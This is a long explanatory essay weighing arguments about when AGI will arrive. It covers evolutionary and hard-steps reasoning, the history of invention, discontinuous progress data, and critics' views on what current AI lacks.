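The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system, but octopuses have good memories and use tools. Our lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from us about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors. Evolution evidently got from worms to fairly clever animals several times, so doing so was probably not very hard.

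But these animals may have a kind of intelligence that can't develop into general reasoning. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody could have turned one into a general reasoner by making it bigger. If an octopus brain is limited in the same way, we can learn little from its evolution about how our own brains evolved.

The unlikely step could also have happened in the shared ancestor. Nervous systems seem to have a single ancient origin. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. In the same way, some obscure feature of an ancient worm may have made large brains possible in all its descendants, and that feature might have been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve.

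All other animals also fall well short of human intelligence. This could mean that the last stretch is very hard to evolve, or equally that the first species to reach human level prevents others from following. Humans have driven many large animals to extinction. Shulman leaves three possibilities open: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from a worm, there is a hard step between clever animals and people, or the worm's nervous system was an unusually good starting point. Only the first fully supports the evolutionary argument, but each rules out many ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve.

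### Hard steps

The timing of evolution is a second kind of evidence. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth and that the Sun's main lifetime is about 10 billion. These times are surprisingly close, since one depends on biology and the other on how fast a star burns hydrogen. If intelligence normally took much less time to evolve, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it normally took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be an odd coincidence. Carter concluded that it normally takes far longer than a star lasts, and that it appears only on the few planets where it evolves improbably early. Observers on those planets would usually appear fairly late in their star's life.

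A step in evolution is "hard" if its average waiting time is much longer than the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, illustrates this with dice. Throwing two sixes in a row is likely in hundreds of throws, but the chance is only about 24 percent in a dozen.

The fossil record can't show how hard a hard step was. Hanson illustrated why with locks. Somebody has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about the attempts that succeed. One lock takes an hour to open on average, another takes ten and another a hundred. In the successful attempts, all three take about the same time, 15 or 20 minutes, because anyone who took longer on one of them ran out of time. The same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average.

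It can, however, suggest how many there were. On the planets that succeed, the hard steps fall like points dropped at random on the habitable period. If there are *n* of them, they cut it into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the last gap is the time left over. On average the final step therefore comes at

*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

of the habitable period. Carter originally put us halfway through, which suggested one hard step, or perhaps two. Later climate models indicated that the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot in only about a billion years, so we are about five-sixths of the way through, which suggests five. Carter preferred six if life started on Mars and so had a little longer.

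This makes a very large number of hard steps unlikely, though luck may have gotten our ancestors through a few. If 80 percent of the available time has passed, the chance that *n* hard steps would all be finished by now, given that they get finished at all, is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 21 percent for seven steps, about 1 percent for twenty, and about one in five billion for a hundred.

For AI, it matters which steps in evolution were hard. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, roughly a thousandth of the habitable period. Even if there were seven hard steps and the last was human intelligence, the chance that any of the others fell within the same 6 million years is under 1 percent. The early steps matter less to engineers, who already have computers and don't need to work out how to make a cell. If the hard steps were ones like the origin of life and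 of complex cells, intelligent aliens may be extremely rare without AGI being any harder to build.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, are more pessimistic about the final step. They estimated how long four transitions would normally take (the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence) and found that the average waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Their result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. They begin by treating every order of magnitude across an enormous range as equally likely, and the evidence never rules out the longest waits, for the same reason that nobody can recognise the million-year lock. They also suggest that human language may have needed a rare combination of mutations that were useless separately, which would be a hard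 step in the part of evolution that engineers care about. Language models have since learned to handle complex grammar without any such combination, but they learned from examples that people produced, so this shows only that the ability is easy to pass on once it exists.

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2025) also questions whether there were any hard steps at all. It starts with five popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The main reason for thinking these improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but the paper argues that evidence of other instances may have been lost. The ancestors of plants captured a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this event was unique. Then they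 recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately done much the same thing some 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, we would not know about them. Alternatively, the first species to make such a step may leave no room for a second to do the same.

Mills and colleagues also explain our late arrival without appealing to luck. Humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of Earth's history. Carter had seen no particular reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed, but the need for oxygen provides one. If people evolved fairly soon after Earth became fit for them, that supports the second premise. This explanation assumes that the rise of oxygen was itself likely,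 and Mills and colleagues say they offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not falsified that model.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a smaller version of Carter's model. Allowing for about 1.5 billion years when evolution had to wait for the planet to change lowers Watson's best estimate from four hard steps to two or three. The most likely early steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and complex cells. Telescopes could eventually help settle this, because Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres like ours to be very rare on other planets, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on planets like Earth.

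Watson still counts the origin of humans as an unlikely step, because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. This hard step would trouble engineers the most, and neither the timing nor the existence of clever animals rules it out. But the timing isn't strong evidence for it either. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats our position near the end of Earth's habitable period as only weak evidence that life seldom develops intelligence.

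### From possible to soon

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect doesn't severely weaken the evolutionary argument. SIA supports it strongly, and SSA supports it moderately when combined with the evidence from clever animals and from timing. That seems about right, and engineers have a further advantage that neither version includes. Even if human intelligence evolved by a fluke, engineers don't have to stumble on the design as evolution did, because they can study working brains and train machines on what people have written.

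This is why Chalmers, replying to critics in a second paper also called *The Singularity*, moved the evolutionary argument to "a secondary role". His main argument became that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. This brain emulation argument doesn't depend on how lucky our ancestors were. He remained fairly sympathetic to SIA and thought octopuses were real evidence that intelligence isn't hard to evolve.

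These arguments give little indication of when human-level AI will arrive. Chalmers chose the phrase "before long", by which he meant within centuries, partly because it made the premises easier to defend. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He didn't base these estimates on evolution. He thought hardware growth was a poor guide to the date because software was the biggest bottleneck.

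Shulman divides the evidence about AI into evidence about how hard the problems are and evidence about how good people are at solving them. Evolution is evidence only about the first. Learning that intelligence is not extremely hard to produce should make AGI this century more likely, mainly by removing the possibility that it is out of reach. But we can't infer from this whether engineers need another twenty years or another two hundred, because both are tiny compared with the half a billion years that evolution took to produce brains.

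## The case that progress is an accumulation of small discoveries

Since we can't infer from evolution how much work remains, people who hold the accumulation view look at the history of invention. They find many small improvements and few moments of genius, and they expect AI to develop the same way.

### Invention as accretion

In the 1920s and 1930s a few American writers rejected the idea that radically new machines come from great men. *The structure of invention* (2007) lists S. C. Gilfillan among them and summarises their shared view of invention as a process of combining existing technologies in new ways.

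Gilfillan, a sociologist who wrote a history of the ship, claimed that important inventions evolve "by petty accretions", as living things do (quoted in Ballandonne, 2017, *On Geniuses and Heroes*). Americans usually credit Robert Fulton with the steamboat. Gilfillan thought Fulton was brilliant but said that the steamship "was never invented, but is still being invented". He also pointed out that several people often arrive at the same invention independently, so no single inventor was necessary.

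Even so, Gilfillan thought Fulton marked a turning point, with slow progress before him and rapid progress after. Fulton's boat made money, which drew other inventors into the business. Small improvements can therefore accumulate at very different speeds, depending on how many people are looking for them.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who corresponded with Gilfillan, put more emphasis on sudden change but thought it was compatible with gradual accumulation. He compared innovation to lightning, which releases all at once electricity that has built up continuously. If he was right, an AI built entirely from small improvements could still disrupt the economy abruptly once it became good enough for businesses to use.

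Stories like these are easy to tell about almost any invention, so measurements are more useful. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, studied cracking, which splits the heavy molecules in crude oil into lighter ones suitable for gasoline. Enos separated the work that led to each process's first commercial plant from the improvements made afterwards. The table shows the inputs that four processes needed to make enough gasoline for 100,000 ton-miles of transport.

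| Process | Hours of labour at first | Hours after improvement | Thousands of gallons of raw material at first | Thousands of gallons after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton (1913 to 1922) | 56.0 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| Tube and Tank (1922 to 1938) | 12.3 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Houdry (1938 to 1942) | 4.7 | no figure | 6.5 | no figure |
| Fluid (1942 to 1955) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

The labour needed fell 140-fold. Improvements within the processes account for a factor of about 34, and switches from one process to the next for a factor of about 4. Such improvements also account for nearly all of a fourfold saving in raw material. New processes sometimes started out worse than the ones they replaced. The Tube and Tank process initially took 12.3 hours of labour, while the improved Burton process took 9.1.

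Enos concluded that the improvements mattered at least as much as the inventions. That seems right, but some of the improvements, such as building larger plants and gaining experience in running them, were hardly discoveries. We also can't tell from the figures how far engineers could have improved the Burton process if nobody had invented a better one, because engineers stopped working on each process once its successor arrived.

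The inventions may also have mattered more than their first results suggest. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the Fluid process was no more profitable than its rivals in 1942, and it took fifty years of improvements to realise its potential. None of those improvements "equalled the genius" of the original idea, which was to keep the powdered catalyst flowing like a liquid. Small improvements produced most of the measurable gains in oil refining, but a larger idea had made many of them possible.

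### Many tools and a lot of knowledge

Hanson applied the accumulation view to AI in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, republished in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky thought an AI that could rewrite its own program might far surpass everyone else within weeks or even hours. Hanson asked why that was any more plausible than a company taking over the world by using its tools to build better tools.

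The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed a plan of this kind for computers in 1962. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

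In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, but nobody deeply understands why it works so well. A good city depends on getting a lot of details right, so we don't expect a genius to discover a theory of cities and design one suddenly far better than the rest. Hanson thinks the same is true of minds, because their parts depend on each other in so many ways that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole thing at once.

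Yudkowsky argued during the 2008 debate that some insights make a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did in physics. Hanson's examples don't rule this out. Engelbart's failure shows that one good set of ideas wasn't enough, but he also had only one team, with unreliable funding.

The other half of Hanson's case is that intelligence depends mostly on knowing a lot. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he defended Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that researchers overrated the importance of design, and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they contained so little knowledge. Hanson found this plausible. Since Cyc contained only a small fraction of what people know, he saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon. In a later post, *Debating Yudkowsky*, he predicted that even superhuman AIs would owe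 their abilities mainly to knowledge and computing power, and only slightly to new designs.

Language models have since shown that knowledge and computing power matter as much as Hanson thought. But he also expected AIs to use Cyc before they could use ordinary human writing, and the opposite happened. Developers found a way to train models on books and web pages, so nobody had to enter the facts one at a time. An AI may well need millions of small pieces of knowledge, but acquiring them need not be slow, because a single method can collect them in bulk.

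Newman estimates, from the amount of information in human DNA, that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of choices optimised by evolution. In *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* (2025), he doubts that the design of current language models reflects anywhere near as many, and concludes that it is very crude. As evidence, he points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while self-driving cars have needed millions.

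One reader objected that learning to drive really takes about fifteen years, since we don't let babies drive. The point about the hours is fair, but fifteen years of childhood is still much less than millions of hours of driving.

A bigger problem is that the number of choices evolution made is a poor estimate of how many steps engineers have left. If AGI needed a hundred million more design choices and researchers made a thousand good ones a year, it would take 100,000 years. But AI systems already do much skilled mental work without most of those choices, so many of them must be unnecessary, or training must find substitutes for them. GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion adjustable connections, by the estimate Newman cites, and no engineer chose their values. Newman's comparison is good evidence that AI designs have a lot of room for improvement, especially in learning from few examples, but we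 can't infer from it how much of that improvement AGI requires.

### How often technology jumps

If technology advances by small steps, its performance should rarely leap far ahead of the previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such leaps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

The study measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been gaining two points a year. At that rate, it would now score 610. If it scores 800 instead, it has gained 200 points, or a hundred years' worth of progress, in five years. The study would record this as a 95-year jump.

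By this measure, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred. Many were in trends with data so sparse or erratic that it was hard to say what anyone should have expected. Only 14 of the largest jumps clearly departed from the earlier trend, and ten events produced all 14. One of these events was the development of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of roughly 7,000 years.

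In the trends AI Impacts studied, clear jumps worth more than a century of progress at the previous rate supplied, on average, about 14 percent of a trend's total progress. The other 86 percent came from smaller or less certain jumps and from ordinary improvement. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so large jumps probably account for a smaller share of progress in technology generally. Still, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found large jumps more common than she had previously thought.

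The results depend a lot on what one measures and how one extends the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of the trend if ships were growing at a steady exponential rate. But warships of the period had been growing faster and faster, and extending that acceleration shrinks the jump to 11 or 13 years. The first transatlantic telegraph was more than 2,000 years ahead for a short message, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

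Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaging 4.6 per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. This suggests that an AI's score on one narrow test is more likely to leap than its overall usefulness. The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years in either. The image-recognition trend covered only two years of earlier contests, so it is weak evidence.

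Performance can also jump without a new discovery. Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. Then an aeroplane made the first non-stop crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record until they could fly far enough to cross. Conversely, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane was a breakthrough, but it flew at about 30 miles an hour. Even if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

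The study is therefore better evidence about how suddenly abilities arrive than about how many ideas they need. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, considers the argument that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, whose discovery would cause a sudden leap. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare. It finds no convincing reason to expect AGI to be different but calls the question open, which seems about right.

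### Far away, or only a matter of pace

People draw two opposite conclusions from the accumulation view. One is that AGI is far away because so much remains to be done. Hanson reached this conclusion because Cyc contained only a small share of human knowledge. Newman is less definite. He wonders whether progress toward AGI will include any "aha" moments or be one long grind. But he thinks some forecasters expect AGI unrealistically soon because they underestimate the skills AI needs for projects that last months.

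The other conclusion is that nothing blocks AGI, so its date depends on how fast people work. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives the example of AlexNet, a program that made a famous advance in image recognition in 2012. He says its design and training method would have looked very familiar to Yann LeCun, who was working on similar networks in 1989. In the 23 years between, people had built faster chips, bigger hard drives, software for running neural networks on graphics processors, and a huge collection of labelled pictures. Karpathy describes AlexNet as the "final assembly" of tens of thousands of small discoveries, most of them made by people who weren't working on AI.

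If Karpathy is right, it would have been hard to get AlexNet ten years earlier by looking for a brilliant idea, but faster or better-funded work on chips and software could have brought it forward. This is close to Moravec's position.

Neither conclusion follows from accumulation alone, because both require an estimate of how many steps remain and how quickly people are completing them. Hanson had an estimate, but it assumed AIs would keep acquiring knowledge about as slowly as they had in the past. People who say only pace matters often have good figures for the growth of computing power but none for the number of steps.

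### One discovery or a hundred

It helps to put Hanson's point about lumpiness into numbers closer to current forecasts. Suppose AGI needs one more discovery, which is equally likely to arrive in any month and takes ten years on average. The chance that it arrives within three years is

1 − *e*<sup>−3/10</sup> = 26 percent

Suppose AGI instead needs a hundred smaller discoveries, one after another, each taking a tenth of a year on average. The average total is still ten years, but the standard deviation is only about one year, and there is almost no chance of finishing within three years.

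The table also shows what happens if research goes three times as fast, which cuts the average wait to 3.3 years in both cases.

| | One discovery | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 10 years | 10 years |
| Standard deviation | 10 years | 1 year |
| Chance of AGI within 3 years | 26% | almost none |
| Chance of AGI within 5 years | 39% | almost none |
| Chance within 3 years at triple the pace | 59% | 16% |
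| Chance within 5 years at triple the pace | 78% | over 99.9% |

Accumulation makes AGI's arrival date more predictable without making it later, but it also makes the chance of AGI by a given year more sensitive to the pace of research. If AGI takes a hundred steps, tripling the pace turns its arrival within five years from almost impossible to almost certain, whereas if it takes one discovery, tripling the pace only doubles the chance. Someone who believes in accumulation should therefore pay close attention to anything that could change the pace, including AI that does research.

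The model assumes we know how many steps remain, but nobody does. The average wait would be three years with 30 steps and thirty years with 300. This uncertainty is much larger than the one-year spread in the table.

It also assumes that every step is equally hard. If each took 2 percent longer than the one before, the hundred steps would take about 31 years instead of ten. If each took 2 percent less time, because earlier discoveries helped with later ones, they would take a little over four. The steps also have to be independent for discoveries that come sooner than expected to offset those that come later. A shortage of chips or a sudden loss of funding would delay them all.

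Finally, the model assumes that people work on one discovery at a time. If separate teams looked for all hundred discoveries from the start, each at the same speed, the average wait would be about six months. That would take far more researchers, and work on many discoveries can't begin until others have been made.

Enos reasoned similarly about the time between an invention and its first commercial use. If this period consists of many independent tasks done in sequence, he argued, the total times should follow a bell curve. For eleven inventions in cracking, the average was about 11 years and the standard deviation roughly half that. In the model above, a spread that wide corresponds to about four equal steps, although bringing a refinery process to market must involve far more than four tasks.

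Thirty-five inventions from many industries took an average of 13.6 years, with a standard deviation of 16.3 years, an even wider spread than the model gives for a single discovery. Freon took one year and the fluorescent lamp took 79. Enos warned that combining such different products could distort the results, which probably explains part of the spread. Still, forecasters who expect AGI to take many small steps should be much less confident about the date than the hundred-step model suggests.

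## The case that a missing discovery sets the date

Forecasters who hold the accumulation view can at least try to estimate how many steps remain. On the breakthrough view, more money and faster chips may not help much until somebody has the missing idea, just as Langley's more powerful engine didn't make up for not knowing how to balance and steer an aircraft.

### Two lines that have to cross

Yudkowsky worked out a careful version of this view in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He says the date of AGI depends on three factors:

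- how much compute is available, which people can measure and which has grown steadily
- how much people know about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure
- how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing"

Knowledge rarely gets lost, so the compute AGI requires should fall over time, while the compute available rises. AGI becomes possible when the available compute reaches the required amount. We have good data on how available compute has grown, but nobody knows how much compute AGI would require today or how quickly that amount is falling.

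A hypothetical example shows how much a discovery could change the date. Suppose available compute grows tenfold every two years, and better methods cut the compute AGI requires tenfold every four. The gap between the two then shrinks by three-quarters of an order of magnitude a year. If AGI requires a thousand times more compute than anyone has, the gap closes in four years. If it requires a trillion times more, the gap closes in sixteen. But if somebody finds a method in the second year that needs a million times less compute, the trillionfold gap closes in eight. Even with a perfect forecast of computing power, we wouldn't know which of these cases we are in.

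Cotra tried to allow for better methods by assuming that they halve the required compute every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that, at this rate, people could have matched the AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much compute. That is hard to believe, because in 2006 making a neural network wider did little good, and networks more than a few layers deep didn't learn properly. A winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged 107 models in 2007 because nobody had a standard way to turn a lot more compute into much better results.

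For some methods, then, no amount of compute is enough, and the falling line doesn't exist until somebody invents a better method. This is the strongest case for the breakthrough view. If today's methods are missing something in the same way, we can't predict when AGI will arrive from the growth of computing power, however steady it is.

Yudkowsky doesn't think we can get the missing number from biology either. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argues that AI will differ from the brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy. The comparison is a little unfair, since more compute has reliably made recent AI systems more capable, which isn't true of electricity by itself. But it shows that we can't assume AGI needs about as much computation as the brain just because we can measure what the brain uses.

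A commenter on the essay made the better objection that the first two factors are connected. The compute used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so compute probably explains more of the past progress. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which adds to their knowledge. This is a good reason to take the compute trend seriously, but it doesn't show how much knowledge AGI requires.

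### Early and late dates from the same ignorance

Yudkowsky infers a fairly early date from this. Researchers want the cheapest and quickest route to AGI, and he thinks three decades is long enough for them to find methods very different from today's. A new method could therefore bring AGI long before the compute trend would. He declined to name a year but admitted that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". Cotra's median at the time was 2050.

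Before GPT-4 existed, he also guessed that the GPT design, scaled up to what Cotra's report considered human size, would stop improving at around GPT-4's level. GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so AI in general kept improving past that level. But developers had changed how they trained their models by then, so we don't know whether the original approach would have stalled.

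Other people use the same premise to argue for late dates. They say that AGI depends on basic science, and that because nobody can schedule basic science, AGI is very unlikely in the next decade. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if we can't tell whether a discovery is 30 years away or 120, we need another reason to think five years is very unlikely.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how a late date for AGI can be an extremely confident forecast even when it seems humble. Someone who is very unsure about AGI might give a median forecast of 50,000 years from now. If the chance is the same every year, they must be about 99 percent sure that nobody will build it in the next thousand years. A late date therefore needs evidence about the missing discovery itself, such as an important ability that AI lacks and that researchers have made little progress on.

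### What critics say is missing

Many researchers think there is such an ability. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about three quarters of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That result doesn't show how long they expected AGI to take. It's also unclear what counts as a current approach. Developers have since put much more effort into training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and one could reasonably call that either more scaling or a new approach.

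LeCun is probably the best-known critic. He left Meta after 12 years and raised a reported $1 billion for a company called AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI is building "world models" meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the results of an action (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

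He supports this with a calculation, which appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, which are roughly words, and nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

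16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 terabytes

By age four, a child has taken in about as much raw data by sight as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

This is correct in bytes, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees usually changes little from one second to the next, while text is already a compressed record of what people found worth writing down. Children born blind also learn to reason well. And developers train leading models on pictures as well as text, so a limit on text alone wouldn't necessarily apply to those models.

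The calculation is also in tension with another common criticism, that people learn from far fewer examples than machines do. If sight counts, a child gets about as much data as a language model, and the gap is enormous only for language. A child who heard a word every waking second would have heard about 58 million words by the age of four, and a typical model trains on roughly 350,000 times as many. LeCun could reply that children need so few words because they have already learned so much by watching, which seems plausible.

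This gap has narrowed in one respect, since current models can often learn a new rule or format from a few examples in their instructions. But this learning doesn't change the model itself, so it is lost unless somebody supplies the examples again or the system keeps notes.

This is the problem of continual learning, and it remained largely unsolved in late 2026. Developers train a model, then release it with the strengths of its connections fixed. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and error, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models imitate what people say instead of learning from what happens when they act. He doubted that more of the same training would correct this.

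It isn't clear how much of this is a scientific problem. Leading developers replace their models every few months, so they have little reason to let each customer's copy learn separately when the next upgrade would discard what it learned. A more serious worry is that models learn too slowly with current methods for this to be useful. Few managers would bother to teach a model a task if it needed a thousand examples and a new employee needed five or ten. In that case, continual learning and learning from few examples are really a single gap, because the first has to wait for progress on the second.

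Critics have also pointed to AI's difficulty with long tasks, which require planning and reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes fifty steps without an error only about 61 percent of the time. That gap has clearly narrowed, at least in software, where by late 2026 AI agents were often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. To do that, they must make few mistakes or catch many of them.

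Reliable generalisation, meaning the ability to cope with situations unlike those in training, is harder to judge. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in late 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) gives some evidence of this weakness. Developers pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers for the skills they want their models to have. The paper compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which experts wrote down their knowledge as rules, and takes it as a sign that models still lack the core of learning. This is only modest evidence, because medical students also need years of worked examples from experts, and the writer moved only "slightly" towards later dates because of it.

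By October 2026 LeCun was making a large exception to his criticism. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that AI only reproduces the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, which they could not have done by repeating what was already known. In both fields a computer can often check an answer, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems. Generalisation has improved most where models can practise easily. It is much less certain that the improvement carries over to management or experimental science, where it may take months to find out whether an answer was right.

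Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks the crucial missing ability is original thought. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes his proposed test, which is to give an AI only the scientific knowledge people had before 1901 and see whether it can derive Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity. Passing would be impressive, but failure would be hard to interpret. People had written far less by 1901, so the AI might fail for lack of training text. Almost no human could pass, so the test is also much stricter than matching people at nearly all mental work.

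### Whether a missing discovery means a long wait

Hassabis nevertheless expects AGI soon. In October 2026 he shortened his forecast from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He said he saw difficult problems ahead but no insurmountable ones, and in April he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. Like LeCun, he has a commercial interest in being right, but his position is consistent, because someone can believe both that AI lacks an important ability and that researchers are about to discover how to provide it.

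One argument compares AGI to a machine with ten components. If engineers have worked out nine over the past few decades, a lack of progress on the tenth would be an odd reason to think the machine is still far away. Having the nine may also make the tenth easier to work out. Researchers might once have needed a full theory of intelligence, but a modest change to an existing design could now be enough.

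This argument depends on the tenth component being about as hard as the others. People tend to solve easier problems first, so the last one may be the hardest, and it may turn out to be several problems. There is also no agreed list of the components. The argument is a good reply to the claim that language models have brought AGI no closer, but it doesn't show that AGI is close.

The blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate the wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI and asks how big the missing discovery is. Modern language models descend from the transformer, a network design from 2017. The transformer belongs to modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, so on his view the field has to go back only as far as deep learning.

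Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. It is nine years since the last discovery as big as the transformer, so the median wait for another is nine more. For one as big as deep learning it is sixteen. His figures match a simple formula, in which *T* is the number of years since the last such discovery and *t* is the number of years ahead:

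chance of another within *t* years = *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

The table's last column applies the formula to a discovery as big as neural networks, which were invented about 70 years ago. Alexander thinks AGI is unlikely to need a discovery that big, because the brain is itself a neural network.

| Chance of another discovery within | As big as the transformer | As big as deep learning | As big as neural networks |
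|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% | 4% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% | 7% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% | 13% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% | 22% |

By this estimate, even people who think AGI needs another discovery as big as deep learning should give it about a one in four chance of arriving within five years. Alexander suspects the wait will be shorter, because far more people now work on AI. He also expects little delay after the discovery. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power for the next idea already exists.

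The formula is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but its only information about AI is a few dates, and its result depends heavily on which dates one chooses. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the reasoning methods of 2024. If AGI needed only one more advance of that size, the formula would give a 60 percent chance within three years.

A more serious problem is that the next big discovery may not be the right one. Deep learning and the transformer were enormous advances, but neither was enough for AGI by itself. If a discovery as big as the transformer had a one in three chance of being the missing one, the 25 percent in the table would fall to about 8 percent. Alexander has shown that needing a breakthrough doesn't justify ignoring the chance of AGI soon, but his figures are too high for anyone who thinks AGI might need two or three breakthroughs.

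He also argues that a new method would take over when language models stopped improving. Companies have little reason to take a risk on other designs while the current one improves with more compute. If it stopped improving, he expects companies would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and then progress would continue at the same rate.

A reader of *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, an essay that expects AGI to come from a new brain-like design, countered that people expect AGI soon mainly because language models have succeeded. If language models turned out to be a dead end, the reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm, if it has one.

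The reader is right that a failure of language models would remove much of the evidence for early dates. But it would also shift a great deal of money and talent to the search for alternatives, on a scale neuroscience has never had. LeCun's company is already working on one. Alexander's few months of confusion would be enough only if one of the existing proposals turned out to work.

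## How engineered devices compare with evolved ones

Evolution and engineers have both produced things that fly, pump blood, detect light and store energy. The speed argument and the evolutionary argument both depend on engineers catching up with evolution on intelligence, so how well engineers have done on these other problems is relevant.

### Kidneys, hearts, leaves and eyes

The best-known comparison is a set of informal estimates made between August 2018 and July 2020. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) credits them to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on that forecast. (TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Christiano estimated how much energy or weight a device needs to do the work of its living counterpart. He concluded that devices are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient in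 use, and a further 100 to 10,000 times costlier to make.

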